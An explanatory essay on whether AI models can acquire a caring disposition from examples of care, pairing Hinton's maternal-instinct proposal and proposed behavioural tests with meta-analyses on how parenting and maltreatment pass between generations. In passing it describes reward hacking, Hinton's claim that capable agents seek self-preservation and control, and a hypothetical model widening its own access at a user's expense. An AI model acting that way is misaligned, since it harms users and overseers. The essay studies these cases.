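# Can AI models learn to care from examples of care in their training data?

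## What would count as a caring disposition in a model, and what as imitation?

A caring disposition is a stable tendency to notice another's needs and act for their good, including in new situations and when doing so hinders other goals. Surface imitation reproduces the words or acts of care only in situations like the training examples. People and other animals who grow up with care tend, to some degree, to care for others in turn. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge collections of human writing that include many examples of care, such as letters to sick friends, nursing manuals, advice columns, and novels about parents. These examples might give a model a lasting concern that guides its actions, or they might teach it little more than the right vocabulary. A single conversation often won't show which has happened.

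### Hinton's proposal

Interest in the question has grown since August 2025, when Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas that developers should build "maternal instincts" into AI. *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* (Egan) explains his reasoning. Hinton expects any capable AI agent to acquire two subgoals, staying alive and gaining control, and doubts that people can keep a much smarter system submissive. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent party controls a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. In his proposal, people would take the baby's place. He argues that the arrangement would last because most such AI mothers "won't want to get rid of the maternal instinct" (quoted in Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*).

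Hinton has continued to make the case in an interview published by GZERO Media (2025) in December 2025, around a New York summit described in TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026), and at the Starmus festival in Tenerife on 20 October 2026. Magdaleno's *KI als Mutter* (2026) and EFE's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) both report the Tenerife talk and stress the contrast between an obedient assistant and the mother in Hinton's picture, who looks after a helpless baby but does not take orders from it.

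Some researchers, including Fei-Fei Li, reject the framing, but the more immediate problem is practical. Hinton told the Las Vegas audience that it was not clear to him how anyone would do this technically. When an interviewer asked in November 2025 whether work had begun, he answered "Not really". *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) takes that reply as the starting point for a technical study. In Tenerife, Hinton questioned whether developers could make a protective disposition that persists in a system able to change its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). The proposal therefore has a goal but no method for reaching it. Evolution shaped how human mothers care, and training might do the same for a language model. Examples of care in the training text are one candidate method, and an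 obvious one to check early because they are already there.

### Acting for someone's good

To care for someone is to act for their good. This is easy to confuse with doing what they ask or pleasing them, because the same action usually does all three. They differ when a person wants something that will hurt them. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, gives the example of a child about to push a metal object into an electrical socket, and points out that caregivers often have to refuse a request or physically step in.

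What entitles a parent to override a child's wishes is less settled. Christian offers four possible grounds. The parent may simply have wishes of their own that override the child's. The parent may be acting for the adult the child will become, who will be glad of it. A person's goals may conflict, so that the carer serves the higher ones. Or some things may be objectively good for a person, whatever that person wants; Christian cites the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who found that wanting and liking are distinct reward systems in the brain. Anyone who tests a model for care faces the same disagreement, so the safest test cases are those in which all four grounds give the same answer.

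Refusal is no proof of care, though. Christian reads E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", in which a Machine supplies people's every material need, as a portrait of failed care, because the people in it lose the ability to look after themselves and one another. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, draws a similar line between caring and catering, and thinks that current AI systems overwhelmingly cater. (Rousse also has a wider sense of the word, in which to care is for something to matter at all, so that a drug cartel cares about its operation. The narrower sense, concern for another's good, is the one at issue with Hinton's mother.)

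Christian's history of AI training methods helps to show why the distinction between caring and imitating care is hard to build into a system, since each method gives the system a different target. At first programmers wrote the behaviour out in code. Reinforcement learning replaced the code with a reward, a number that the system learns by trial and error to make as large as possible. A system can often increase its reward without doing what its designers intended. One agent was meant to win a boat race but was rewarded for points, so it left the course and circled a harbour where bonus items kept reappearing. Christian describes the same failure in a family. The economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet, and discovered that she was force-feeding him water. She was repeatedly performing an act of care, but in a way that was bad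 for her brother.

Around 2000, researchers began to let systems work out the reward themselves by observing people's behaviour and inferring their goals. A Stanford team used human demonstrations in this way to teach a model helicopter to perform stunts. Christian sees this as the first real resemblance to caregiving, because the system adopts another's goals as its own. But it adopts whatever goals it infers from the behaviour, so it would help a compulsive gambler keep gambling.

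In 2017, in a step that led to ChatGPT, researchers trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by having people compare a few hundred pairs of video clips and pick whichever looked more like one. Researchers later applied this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to language. Crowd-workers choose between two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward for the model being trained. Approval is surely closer to a person's good than points in a boat race. But raters see the reply and almost never what happened to the person who received it, so a reply that sounds caring can get as much reward as one that helps.

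### How a language model learns

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a very large body of text. Nobody marks the passages that deserve imitation. To predict well, the model has to capture how hospice nurses answer frightened people and also how swindlers answer them.

Post-training, the last stage, turns this text predictor into an assistant by training it on dialogues, ratings or tasks. It includes the kind of human feedback just described. Given a desperate letter, a model that has only been pretrained will continue writing the letter, while a post-trained model will reply to the sender.

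Some developers add midtraining between pretraining and post-training. The model still predicts text, but its developers select the documents for a purpose. These documents are often synthetic, meaning that a model wrote them to serve as training data. They might be invented reports of how AI systems behave, for example. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) prints replies from a model midtrained for compassion beside those of a baseline. Answering someone unsure how to support their child, the compassion model opens by acknowledging "a tough and emotional time for both of you". A model could produce this caring language with or without a caring disposition.

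A persona is a character, with linked traits and habits, that a model has learned to portray, such as a nurse, a swindler or a helpful assistant. Because the traits are linked, training a model on one may also strengthen others. If patient people in the training text also tend to be honest, a model that learns to portray patience may become more honest too. But the ability to portray so many characters is also a reason to doubt that a caring persona reflects a caring disposition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), summarizing a research agenda by Haas and colleagues, notes that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives, with no stable standpoint behind them.

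A model generalizes when it applies what it learned to cases unlike those in its training data. A model that has read about comforting widows and then comforts a widower has barely generalized. A model has generalized much further if it has read only about comforting the bereaved and then warns a cheerful customer that a contract will ruin him.

### Receiving care and observing it

A child can learn about care by receiving it, as when someone feeds them or picks them up after a fall, or by observing it between other people, at home or in stories. Balogh emphasizes this difference, arguing that Seneca's letters and *To Kill a Mockingbird* can show readers how to be good to someone but do not raise them, and that the need to look in such books for what concerns another person usually comes from a parent.

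A model trained on human text mostly learns about care from scenes between other people, such as a mother in a novel comforting her son. In post-training, people rate and correct the model's own replies, but correcting someone does not by itself amount to looking after them. Even Balogh's deliberate attempt at an upbringing works by correction. A "mother" network reviews the actions that a "child" network proposes, blocks the harmful ones, substitutes the right action and passes on its judgements. The simulated people who need water are third parties, and the child network never needs any itself.

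A system that learns by observation can also learn the wrong thing. In Christian's example, a system that watches a person reach for a cup of coffee should learn to get that person the coffee, but might learn to get coffee for itself. Similarly, a model trained on stories about care could learn to act as the carer does, or only to describe carers convincingly. Children and young animals receive care, so how far findings about them apply to language models depends a good deal on whether observing care can have the same effects as receiving it.

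### Five tests

The central difficulty, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), is that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. They propose testing for competence, the capacity to reach acceptable answers for the right reasons, because a series of acceptable answers does not establish that a model has it. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, they think such competence is probably the best evidence for reliable moral conduct at scale.

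We can test for a caring disposition by changing the circumstances and checking whether the model still helps. The tests should vary who needs help, the kind of situation, how much the model must give up to help, what it learns afterwards, and whether helping takes action or only words. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* denies that current models have moral competence in the strong sense, which requires motivation and concern for others. These tests concern only conduct, so we can run them whether or not we accept that claim.

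Balogh's simulated world illustrates the change of recipient. Two people, Anna and Béla, may become thirsty, and the child network can either bring them water or do its own task, which earns it a reward. Later, the network encounters two new people, Cili and Dani. If it had learned only to bring water to Anna, it would leave them thirsty. For a language model, the equivalent might be training on texts about kindness to animals and then talking with a rude and lonely pensioner.

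New kinds of situation are harder, because the familiar caring act may be the wrong one. In Balogh's world, the water is sometimes poisoned. With two steps left before the deadline, the network has to replace the water first, because handing over the poisoned water would harm the person and doing something else would leave too little time to help safely. A low visible error can also hide gaps in what a network has learned. When Balogh weighted the mother network's lessons by what the child was currently doing, the mother's visible error fell to 10⁻⁶, but its error over all combinations of situation and action was 13–27%. Training on actions the child had not chosen closed the gap.

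Language models are trained on so much text that a tester can rarely be sure a situation is new to them. The wording of the test can also reveal the answer. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object that existing tests rely too heavily on ready-made scenarios with the moral features already highlighted. A model may respond well to a need that the question points out but miss the same need when nobody mentions it. Noticing needs is half of the definition of care, so a fair test has to let the model notice them without help.

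Another test is whether a system still helps when it has to give something up. Balogh compares the child network to a child playing a video game who knows how to fetch a glass of water but may not interrupt the game for someone who is thirsty. Suppose a system loses a fixed amount of reward, P, whenever it neglects someone. It will neglect them once its own task brings over P more reward than helping does, however reliably it helped when the task brought less. Balogh's network avoids this with a veto that removes harmful actions before the network compares rewards. A tester of a language model has to gradually increase what the model must give up to help, and see where it stops helping. Few human carers would help no matter what they had to give up, so the test is more likely to show a degree of care than to give a yes or no.

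Later training matters because a model usually receives more training after it has learned from examples of care. Post-training follows midtraining, and a company may then train the same model further to write code or sell insurance. In Balogh's world, the child's measure of what is acceptable survives further learning as long as contamination from later sources stays below a threshold. In a second version, a check rejects any update that would lose the required judgements. Networks with these protections caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a world in which 27 fixed roles cover every situation and action. A language model would mostly have to recognise the same need in differently worded requests, which Balogh leaves to later work.

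The remaining test compares what a model says with what it does. *Alignment midtraining for animals* asked models for the most efficient way to convince humans to give AI systems more autonomy. The baseline rambled about AI destroying everyone, while the compassion model wrote about systems that "genuinely serve and benefit humans". The second answer is plainly better to read, but it doesn't show how the model would act. To learn whether the model would widen its own access at a user's expense, researchers have to give it the tools and opportunity to do so and observe what it does.

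### A user in distress

Suppose a man tells an AI assistant at two in the morning that his wife has left and he has not slept for days, then asks how far he can exceed the labelled dose of his sleeping tablets. Two models both say they are sorry, decline to give a number, ask whether anyone is with him and urge him to call a doctor or a crisis line. Model A has a caring disposition, while Model B reproduces a pattern from many similar conversations in its training data. Model B would probably still respond well to a teenager or a bad-tempered widower, because the pattern depends on the tablets and the sleeplessness, not on who mentions them. Testing the models on new recipients would therefore probably not distinguish them.

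Now suppose the assistant can operate the man's bank account. He mentions the separation and the bad nights in passing, while asking for help with a change of address. An hour later, in high spirits, he tells the assistant to move all his savings to a betting site to win back what he lost last week. Nothing in the request itself suggests a crisis. B makes the transfer and wishes him luck. A connects the request with what he said earlier, explains why it has paused, and asks if he would wait until the morning. If he insists, A may have to give way, since the money is his and a good carer does not run another adult's life. Even then, his good influenced what A did. If the company that runs the assistant rewards it for every completed transfer, the case also tests whether the assistant will act for his good when that means giving up a reward.

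B's pattern can also fail in the other direction. When a hospice nurse asks about the safe limit of the same tablets for a patient who cannot sleep, B responds to the familiar words with sympathy and the number of a crisis line, while A answers her question.

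## How much does the care people received predict the care they give?

Psychologists have compared the parenting people received with the parenting they later gave. They find a link for both good and bad care, but it is much weaker than the familiar belief that people raised with love or cruelty go on to raise their own children the same way. The hope that examples of care could make a model caring rests on that belief.

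### Correlation and variance

Researchers usually report the strength of such a link as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. To calculate it, they express each person's scores for care received and care given in standard deviations from the average (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average). They multiply each person's two scores together and take the mean of the products. If ranking people by care received and by care given produced the same order, r would be close to 1, and if the two were unrelated, it would be about 0. On average, someone whose upbringing was one standard deviation warmer than average will be r standard deviations warmer than average as a parent.

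Squaring the correlation r gives the share of the variance in one measure that the other "explains." Suppose we guessed that each of a thousand parents was of average warmth. If we then learned how warm each one's own upbringing was and adjusted our guesses accordingly, the average squared error would fall by a fraction equal to r squared. "Explains" doesn't mean "causes" here, since two things can correlate because a third, such as poverty or shared genes, affects both.

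### Ordinary parenting

The best estimate for ordinary families comes from *Intergenerational stability in parenting across two generations* (Geeraerts, Spitzer and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 408 effect sizes from 24 data sets. All the studies followed families over time and measured parenting in two successive generations. Seventeen of the data sets came from the United States, according to a brief of the same title by the HEDCO Institute (2025), an education research centre at the University of Oregon. The children were about 13 on average when researchers measured the parenting they received. About 15 years later, researchers measured the parenting they gave.

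The average correlation between the care people received and the care they gave was .12, with a 95% interval from .09 to .16. At .12, care received accounts for about 1.4% of the variance in care given. At the top of the interval, it accounts for 2.6%. Several checks found little sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish striking results and not dull ones.

If care received and care given both follow a bell curve, a correlation of .12 means that about 54 of every 100 people whose upbringing was warmer than the median will be warmer than the median as parents, compared with about 46 of every 100 people from the colder half. This difference is too small to identify good parents individually, but across a whole country, a shift from 46 to 54 would affect many children.

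Geeraerts and colleagues sorted parenting into four dimensions and found that acceptance and negativity in the older generation predicted the younger generation's parenting better than autonomy support and structure did. The HEDCO Institute defines acceptance as the emotional bond and the parent's expression of positive feelings, and negativity as harmful behaviour, anger and resentment. Autonomy support means guiding a child without pressure or domination, and structure means setting rules and monitoring what the child does. A parent's feelings towards the child therefore seem to have mattered more than rules or guidance. The link between generations was also stronger when the older parent was a mother, and when researchers had measured the upbringing earlier in childhood. According to a project report on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, closeness between parents and adolescents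 predicted the adolescents' later thinking about children and parenthood more strongly than conflict or the balance of power did. The same project has gathered the individual records from 16 studies, which should make it clearer in which families the link is strong.

The .12 figure supports only limited conclusions about learning to care, because it concerns people raising their own children, a role they once saw their own parents perform. It doesn't measure whether a warm upbringing also makes someone kinder to a stranger or a sick colleague, and the definition of a caring disposition requires care to extend that far.

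The other limit can make upbringing look less important than it is. A correlation reflects only differences between people. Nearly all children learn to talk from the speech around them, but because nearly all of them hear enough of it, the amount they hear would hardly predict which adults can talk. Similarly, almost everyone in these 24 data sets received a good deal of care from someone, and r doesn't reflect whatever that common minimum contributes to adult kindness. The .12 therefore measures what somewhat better or worse care adds, and can't be used to predict how people who had received no care would turn out.

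### Attachment

Research on attachment, the bond between a child and their caregiver, gives larger numbers. Researchers first interview adults about their childhood relationships to assess their attachment representation, which is how they now think and talk about those relationships. Adults who can discuss them openly and coherently, and who treat them as important, are classified as secure-autonomous. Researchers then assess the adult's child. A securely attached child typically turns to the parent for comfort when upset and goes back to playing once calm.

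In 1995 Marinus van IJzendoorn combined the early studies and found a correlation of .47 between parents being secure-autonomous and their children being secure, which explains about 22% of the variance. *Narrowing the transmission gap* (2016) combined 95 samples covering 4,819 caregivers and their children and found a correlation of .31, or just under 10% of the variance. The early figure was probably too high, because newer studies had found smaller effects than older ones, and unpublished studies smaller effects than published ones. The correlation for parents whom interviewers had classed as unresolved also fell, from .31 to .21. "Unresolved" roughly means that they became confused or disoriented when they spoke of a loss or of abuse.

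Verhage, Fearon and colleagues (2018), in *Examining Ecological Constraints on the Intergenerational Transmission of Attachment*, used the records of individual families from 58 studies. Across 4,396 parent-child pairs, they found a correlation of .29 between parents' and children's attachment. The two later analyses draw on much the same literature, so their close agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Using the individual records, Verhage's team also found that the link between secure parents and secure children was weaker in families at risk and among adolescent parents, and stronger for older children. By contrast, Geeraerts and colleagues found no sign that the stability of ordinary parenting depended on how much risk families faced.

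The attachment correlation of .29 is based on the adult's present state of mind, not the care that adult received, so comparing it with the .12 for parenting doesn't show that attachment passes down the generations more than twice as strongly. A woman whose father beat her may have thought hard about it, perhaps with the help of a good marriage or a therapist, and may now describe it clearly, without excusing it or being overwhelmed by it. An interviewer can class her as secure-autonomous. If her son is securely attached, the pair raises the attachment correlation. In a study that began with her father's behaviour, the same family would count as evidence against transmission.

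There is some direct evidence that the two starting points come apart. *Parental History of Childhood Maltreatment and Offspring Attachment Insecurity and Disorganization* pooled studies that began with what had happened to the parents. Parents' own maltreatment did not significantly predict disorganized attachment in their children, in which a child shows no consistent way of seeking comfort. Most of those studies relied on parents' memories and almost all involved mothers of young children, so the absence of a clear effect is only weak evidence that there is none. (Even with the interview as the starting point, how sensitively parents respond to their children explains only part of the link, a puzzle known as the transmission gap.)

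The .12 figure is more relevant to whether examples of care can teach care, because it starts from the care people actually received. The attachment studies start later, after each person has interpreted their experience.

### Maltreatment

Researchers have studied abuse and neglect far more than kindness. In *Testing the cycle of maltreatment hypothesis*, Madigan, Cyr and colleagues (2019) gathered 142 studies of whether parents who were maltreated as children have children who are also maltreated. In the 80 samples that dealt with maltreatment in general, they found a difference between groups of 0.45 standard deviations (d = 0.45), which corresponds to a correlation of about .22. *Umbrella synthesis of meta‐analyses on child maltreatment antecedents and interventions*, a review of reviews, reported a similar effect (d = 0.47). A parent's own maltreatment was the strongest predictor that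 review covered, but it is still a fairly weak one.

Averages like these don't show how often the pattern breaks. Madigan, Turgeon and colleagues (2025) therefore sorted families into four groups in a later analysis, *Patterns of continuity and discontinuity of childhood maltreatment across generations*. Across 30 studies with 76,047 parent-child pairs, they estimated that both parent and child had experienced childhood maltreatment in 17.1% of families, only the parent in 23.6%, only the child in 11.4%, and neither in 47.8%.

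The 17.1% is a share of all parents, not the chance that a parent with a history of maltreatment will have a child who is maltreated. Parents with that history make up 17.1 + 23.6 = 40.7% of the total, and 17.1 ÷ 40.7, or about 42%, of them had a child who was maltreated. Among the other parents, the figure is 11.4 ÷ (11.4 + 47.8), or about 19%. The risk is therefore slightly more than twice as high for parents with a history of maltreatment, but more than half of them did not have a child who was maltreated.

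The largest study of the subject, *Who maltreats?* (McKenzie, Thompson and colleagues, 2021), had very different results. It used child protection records from Queensland, Australia, for 32,574 parents and their children. The same calculation gives about 24% for parents with a record of being maltreated as children and about 3% for parents without one.

| | Both generations | Parent only | Child only | Neither | Risk to child if parent has a history | Risk to child if not |
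|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled studies, any maltreatment | 17.1% | 23.6% | 11.4% | 47.8% | 42% | 19% |
| Pooled studies, physical abuse | 18.5% | 23.2% | 9.0% | 49.3% | 44% | 15% |
| Pooled studies, sexual abuse | 16.2% | 13.9% | 18.9% | 51.0% | 54% | 27% |
| Pooled studies, neglect (five studies) | 9.7% | 21.4% | 13.2% | 55.7% | 31% | 19% |
| Queensland records | 2.2% | 6.9% | 2.8% | 88.0% | 24% | 3% |

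### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the difference comes from who was in the studies. McKenzie and colleagues studied a broad part of a state's population, and about 9% of the parents had a record as victims. In the pooled estimate, the share with a history is 41%. Among the pooled studies that Madigan and colleagues could classify by income and status, 15 recruited poor families and only four recruited a mixture. Queensland supplied 43% of all the pairs in the pooled analysis, but the statistical model estimates what a typical study finds, so small samples of troubled families still carry a lot of weight.

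The results also depend on how cases are counted. Official records miss the many cases that nobody reports. In studies that used records for the parents' childhoods, the share of families continuing the cycle was 15.7 percentage points lower than in studies that used questionnaires. The Queensland children were also less than six years old on average, so some families that appeared to have broken the cycle may not have continued it yet.

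These differences lower both of the Queensland risks, but they reduce the smaller one by a larger proportion, so a doubling of risk becomes nearly an eightfold increase. Part of the reason is arithmetic, because a family history cannot multiply the risk by eight where almost one child in five is maltreated without one. Surveillance may also contribute, because an agency that already knows a family is more likely to notice and record the next incident. The correlation between the two generations, calculated from the same four percentages, is about .25 in the pooled studies and .28 in Queensland. The Queensland ratio could therefore sound alarming and the 24% reassuring, even though both describe a link of about the same strength.

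Some of this harm also comes from people other than the parent. The Queensland records identify who harmed the child, but most studies do not, so both analyses by Madigan and colleagues had to include cases in which a parent suffered abuse and somebody else later abused the child. This matters most for sexual abuse, because the parent who suffered it is rarely the one who inflicts it on the child, especially if that parent is the mother. She may be living in the same dangerous household or neighbourhood, or drinking heavily and failing to notice a threat. Failing to protect a child is a failure of care, so it belongs in the count. But the pooled 42% includes families like one in which a mother's brother abuses her daughter, and that mother has not passed on the way her own parents treated her.

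A study by Cathy Spatz Widom and colleagues avoids several of these problems, and Madigan and colleagues single it out for its rigour in their 2019 analysis. It followed about 900 children with recorded maltreatment between 1967 and 1971, and 667 matched children, for about 40 years. About 21% of the parents with a history of maltreatment maltreated their own children in some way, compared with 11.7% of the matched parents. This is a correlation of about .13, close to the figure for ordinary parenting. The matching probably explains part of the drop, since it also made the two groups' circumstances more alike. Parents who had been physically abused were no more likely than the comparison group to physically abuse their children, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people copy what their parents did to them.

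### Error, memory and missing families

All of these figures come from imperfect measurements, and some of the imperfections, the simplest being random error, make the link look weaker than it is. A measure's reliability is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people. The observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If both reliabilities are .6, a true correlation of .20 would show up as .12. Errors of this size are realistic. Madden, Domoney and colleagues (2015), in *Intergenerational transmission of parenting*, asked 146 English couples how their own parents had treated them, then filmed each parent with their two-year-old for two minutes of free play and five minutes with a book. Trained raters who watched the films agreed with one another at a level of only about .6.

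Madden and colleagues report four correlations between .18 and .28, but these are the only ones of 44 that reached statistical significance, and chance alone would produce about two. They are weak evidence that measurement error is hiding a stronger effect. Correcting for that error is reasonable in principle, but it raises the .12 correlation only to perhaps .20, or 4% of the variance, unless the measures are much less reliable than the correction assumes.

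Parenting also varies from one year to the next, so a single visit is a poor guide to how somebody parents over a whole childhood. Rimehaug, Wallander and Berg-Nielsen (2011), in *Group and individual stability of three parenting dimensions*, gave 150 parents the same questionnaire twice, nine months apart. Warmth was fairly stable, though less so than personality, and protectiveness was only moderately stable. If parents' own answers change within nine months, we should not expect their parenting to closely match that of their mothers and fathers after 15 years.

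Memory is a bigger problem in research on abuse. Baldwin, Reuben and colleagues (2019), in *Agreement Between Prospective and Retrospective Measures of Childhood Maltreatment*, compared what adults recalled with records made at the time by observers or agencies. Of the people with maltreatment on record, 52% did not report it later, and 56% of those who did report maltreatment had no matching record. The two methods identify largely different groups of people, and it isn't obvious which is more accurate, since agencies miss cases and adults forget or keep silent. Nivison, Filetti and colleagues (2024), in *Agreement between retrospective and prospective assessments of childhood abuse revisited*, found that long interviews about childhood agreed with earlier records far better than the usual questionnaires do. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the interviews reached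 .56, compared with .19 in the analysis by Baldwin and colleagues.

When people forget at random, some families are put in the wrong groups, which narrows the gap between the groups. Memory errors can also widen it. A depressed father may remember his childhood as bleaker than it was and judge his own parenting harshly in the same sitting, which creates an apparent link between the two. *Intergenerational transmission of child maltreatment using a multi-informant multi-generation family design* tested for this with reports from mothers, fathers and children in 63 families. Abuse was linked across generations regardless of who reported it, but neglect was linked only when one person reported on both generations. Geeraerts and colleagues found the reverse for ordinary parenting, where the link was weaker if one person described both the parenting received and the parenting given. This is possibly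 because their studies collected the two descriptions years apart, so a passing mood is unlikely to have affected both.

The studies also miss some people. Geeraerts and colleagues found weaker links in studies that had lost more of their participants, perhaps because families in serious trouble are the hardest to keep in touch with. Studies that start with parents and ask about their past leave out people who were abused and never had children.

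Looking back from maltreated children to their parents can also mislead people who work with such families. In the pooled figures, 60% of the children who suffered maltreatment had a parent with the same history, so a social worker who meets only those children will see the cycle continuing in most cases. Among all parents with a history of maltreatment, the cycle continued in 42% of cases.

### Odds

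The corrections could raise the figure for ordinary parenting to about .20 and somewhat lower the figures for maltreatment, but upbringing still would not determine how people treat their children. In Queensland, three in four parents with a record of being maltreated as children had no record of harming a child. Among parents who did have a record of harming a child, 56% had no record of being maltreated as children.

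McKenzie and colleagues found that parents who continued the cycle of maltreatment had suffered it more often, and had their first child younger, than parents who broke the cycle. They also had about twice the odds of having three or more children, although each additional child gives another chance for an incident to be recorded. An earlier review cited by Madigan and colleagues found that people with a history of maltreatment were less likely to repeat it if they had warm, stable relationships with a partner, a sibling or a parent. Luck is unlikely to fully explain who has these relationships because, as Madigan and colleagues point out, the severity of the abuse may affect who is able to form them. Still, a good marriage at 30 is a form of care received long after childhood, and its effects will appear as unexplained variance in a study that measures care only in the first 18 years.

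## What passes caregiving on, and what remains unexplained?

Attachment researchers' standard explanation of how caregiving passes from one generation to the next centers on parents' sensitivity, their ability to notice a child's signals, read them correctly and respond promptly and appropriately. In this explanation, how parents now see their own childhoods (their attachment representation) shapes their sensitivity, which then shapes the child's attachment. The sensitivity researchers have measured so far explains only about a quarter of the link between parents' attachment representation and their child's attachment. If the explanation were complete, a careful observer of parents at home could see everything that passes to the child.

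### From representation to attachment

Parents who avoid or dwell on their own past may find a baby's signals harder to read, according to *Adult Attachment Representations, Parental Responsiveness, and Infant Attachment* (van IJzendoorn, 1995). Some parents describe their own mothers as loving, then recall hiding whenever they got hurt, without noticing the contradiction. A crying child may stir memories the parent would rather avoid, so the parent turns the child away, and the child learns to hide distress. Other parents are so absorbed in old grievances that they respond warmly to one signal and miss the next, and their children may learn to cry harder. Parents who can think clearly about their own childhood, good or bad, have less need to shut out what their baby is expressing.

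Researchers usually assess the child in the Strange Situation, a laboratory procedure in which the parent twice leaves briefly and returns. Secure infants seek comfort at the reunion. Avoidant infants keep playing and look away, although one study found that their heart rates rose as much as those of secure infants. The procedure records how a child seeks comfort, not how the child treats others, so even a complete explanation of the chain would leave open how a secure child becomes a caring adult.

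### The transmission gap

The arithmetic of the chain is simple:

whole link = (step 1 × step 2) + remainder

Step 1 is the correlation between the parent's representation and their sensitivity, and step 2 is the correlation between sensitivity and the child's attachment. We multiply them because each step passes on only a fraction of a difference. If parents who are one standard deviation more secure are a third of a standard deviation more sensitive, their children can gain only a third of the benefit of a full standard deviation of sensitivity.

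For step 1, van IJzendoorn combined ten samples with 389 parent-child pairs. Secure-autonomous parents scored 0.72 standard deviations higher on sensitivity than other parents, which corresponds to a correlation of .34. For step 2, he took a correlation of .32 from an earlier review. The route through sensitivity therefore contributes .34 × .32, or about .11. The whole link in his data was .47, which leaves .36 unexplained. This transmission gap is more than three-quarters of the link.

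Newer studies had reported a stronger second step, so van IJzendoorn repeated the calculation with .40 instead of .32. The remainder fell only slightly, from .36 to .33.

If anything, his method overstated the role of sensitivity. Some of the .32 correlation arises because secure-autonomous parents tend both to be sensitive and to have secure children for other reasons. If we use the same three correlations to hold the parent's representation constant, the second step falls to about .18 and the route through sensitivity to .06.

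*Narrowing the transmission gap* revisited the problem in 2016 with two more decades of research. The gap was smaller in the more recent studies, but sensitivity still did not explain the whole link. Some narrowing was inevitable, because the whole link had shrunk to .31, less than the unexplained part alone had been before.

The second step has shrunk too. Madigan, Deneault and colleagues (2024), in *Maternal and paternal sensitivity*, pooled results for 22,914 child-caregiver pairs and found a correlation of .25 between sensitivity and secure attachment. It was .26 for mothers and .21 for fathers, a difference that could be due to chance. If we combine these later figures with the older estimate of .34 for the first step, sensitivity explains about 27% of the link, compared with 23% in 1995. The unexplained gap is smaller mostly because the link itself is weaker in the later figures.

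| | Whole link | Step 1 | Step 2 | Through sensitivity | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 figures | .47 | .34 | .32 | .11 | .36 |
| With a stronger second step | .47 | .34 | .40 | .14 | .33 |
| With representation held constant in step 2 | .47 | .34 | .18 | .06 | .41 |
| Later figures, with the 1995 first step | .31 | .34 | .25 | .09 | .22 |

### Poor measurement

A gap could appear even if sensitivity accounted for all of the transmission, because researchers measure sensitivity badly. They often film a parent for a few minutes and treat those minutes as representative of a year of care. A father who plays attentively on camera may not get up when the baby wakes at night.

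Error in the sensitivity scores weakens both steps, so the true product equals the observed product divided by the scores' reliability. For sensitivity to explain the whole link, that reliability would have to be as low as .11 ÷ .47, or about .23, with the 1995 figures, and about .27 with the later ones. Reliability that low is very poor, but it is possible for a short film, since two raters can agree perfectly about ten minutes that were unlike the rest of the week.

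Madigan, Deneault and colleagues found a larger correlation between mothers' sensitivity and attachment when researchers observed for longer, when raters agreed better and when less time passed between the two assessments. We would expect this pattern if error were hiding part of the effect. The correlation also depended on which attachment test researchers used. *The implications of parent mental health and wellbeing for parent-child attachment* points out that these tests may not all measure the same thing, so the size of the gap may vary with the choice of test.

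Raters may also be measuring too few aspects of caregiving. In *Bridges across the intergenerational transmission of attachment gap* (2018), van IJzendoorn and Bakermans-Kranenburg argue that researchers should count autonomy support, limit-setting, protection, warmth and the repair of mismatches as well as sensitivity. Suppose a mother mistakes her son's tiredness for hunger, sees him push the bottle away and picks him up instead. A rater may lower her score for the mistake, but the boy may have learned that she corrects her misunderstandings.

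### Understanding the child's mind

Another candidate is parental mentalization, a parent's tendency to think about what the child is thinking and feeling. Researchers often measure it from what parents say to their babies. If a baby keeps reaching for her mother's watch, saying that the baby is interested in it counts as an appropriate remark, while saying that she is bored with it counts as a misreading. The two kinds of remark are almost uncorrelated, so a parent who often talks about the baby's mind may still often get it wrong.

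*Mind Matters*, a meta-analysis by Zeegers, Colonnesi and colleagues, found a correlation of .30 between parents' mentalization and infants' attachment security, slightly higher than the .25 for sensitivity. Controlling for sensitivity reduced the correlation for mentalization only to .24. Together the two measures explained 12% of the variance in attachment, about twice what sensitivity explains alone. The estimate for mentalization is less certain because it is based on 974 parent-infant pairs, compared with 6,664 for sensitivity.

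This makes mentalization a good predictor of attachment, but to explain the transmission gap it must also depend on the parent's own attachment representation. There is some evidence that it does, since adults who speak coherently about their childhoods are more likely to explain their own parents' behaviour by motives and intentions. But Zeegers and colleagues did not include parents' representations in their analysis, so it does not show how much of the gap mentalization explains. Van IJzendoorn and Bakermans-Kranenburg concluded in 2018 that mentalization had not yet fulfilled its promise.

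The research still helps clarify what care consists of. Zeegers and colleagues note that nearly all adults can work out what someone else might be feeling, but it takes effort and they often don't bother. A parent can have this skill and rarely use it with their child. The skill alone doesn't meet the definition of a caring disposition, which requires a tendency to notice needs.

### Different families, different children

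Verhage, Fearon and colleagues (2018) found that the link between parents' and children's attachment is weaker in families at risk. This may be because a parent who works nights or is avoiding a violent partner cannot always act on good intentions.

Van IJzendoorn describes a sharper comparison from Israeli kibbutzim. In some, professional caregivers looked after infants during the day and the infants slept at home. Mothers' representations predicted their infants' attachment in the usual way. In others, infants also spent the night in communal quarters, and the link was weaker. Whatever a mother passes on seems to need enough time with the child, possibly including the hours when the child is most likely to be frightened.

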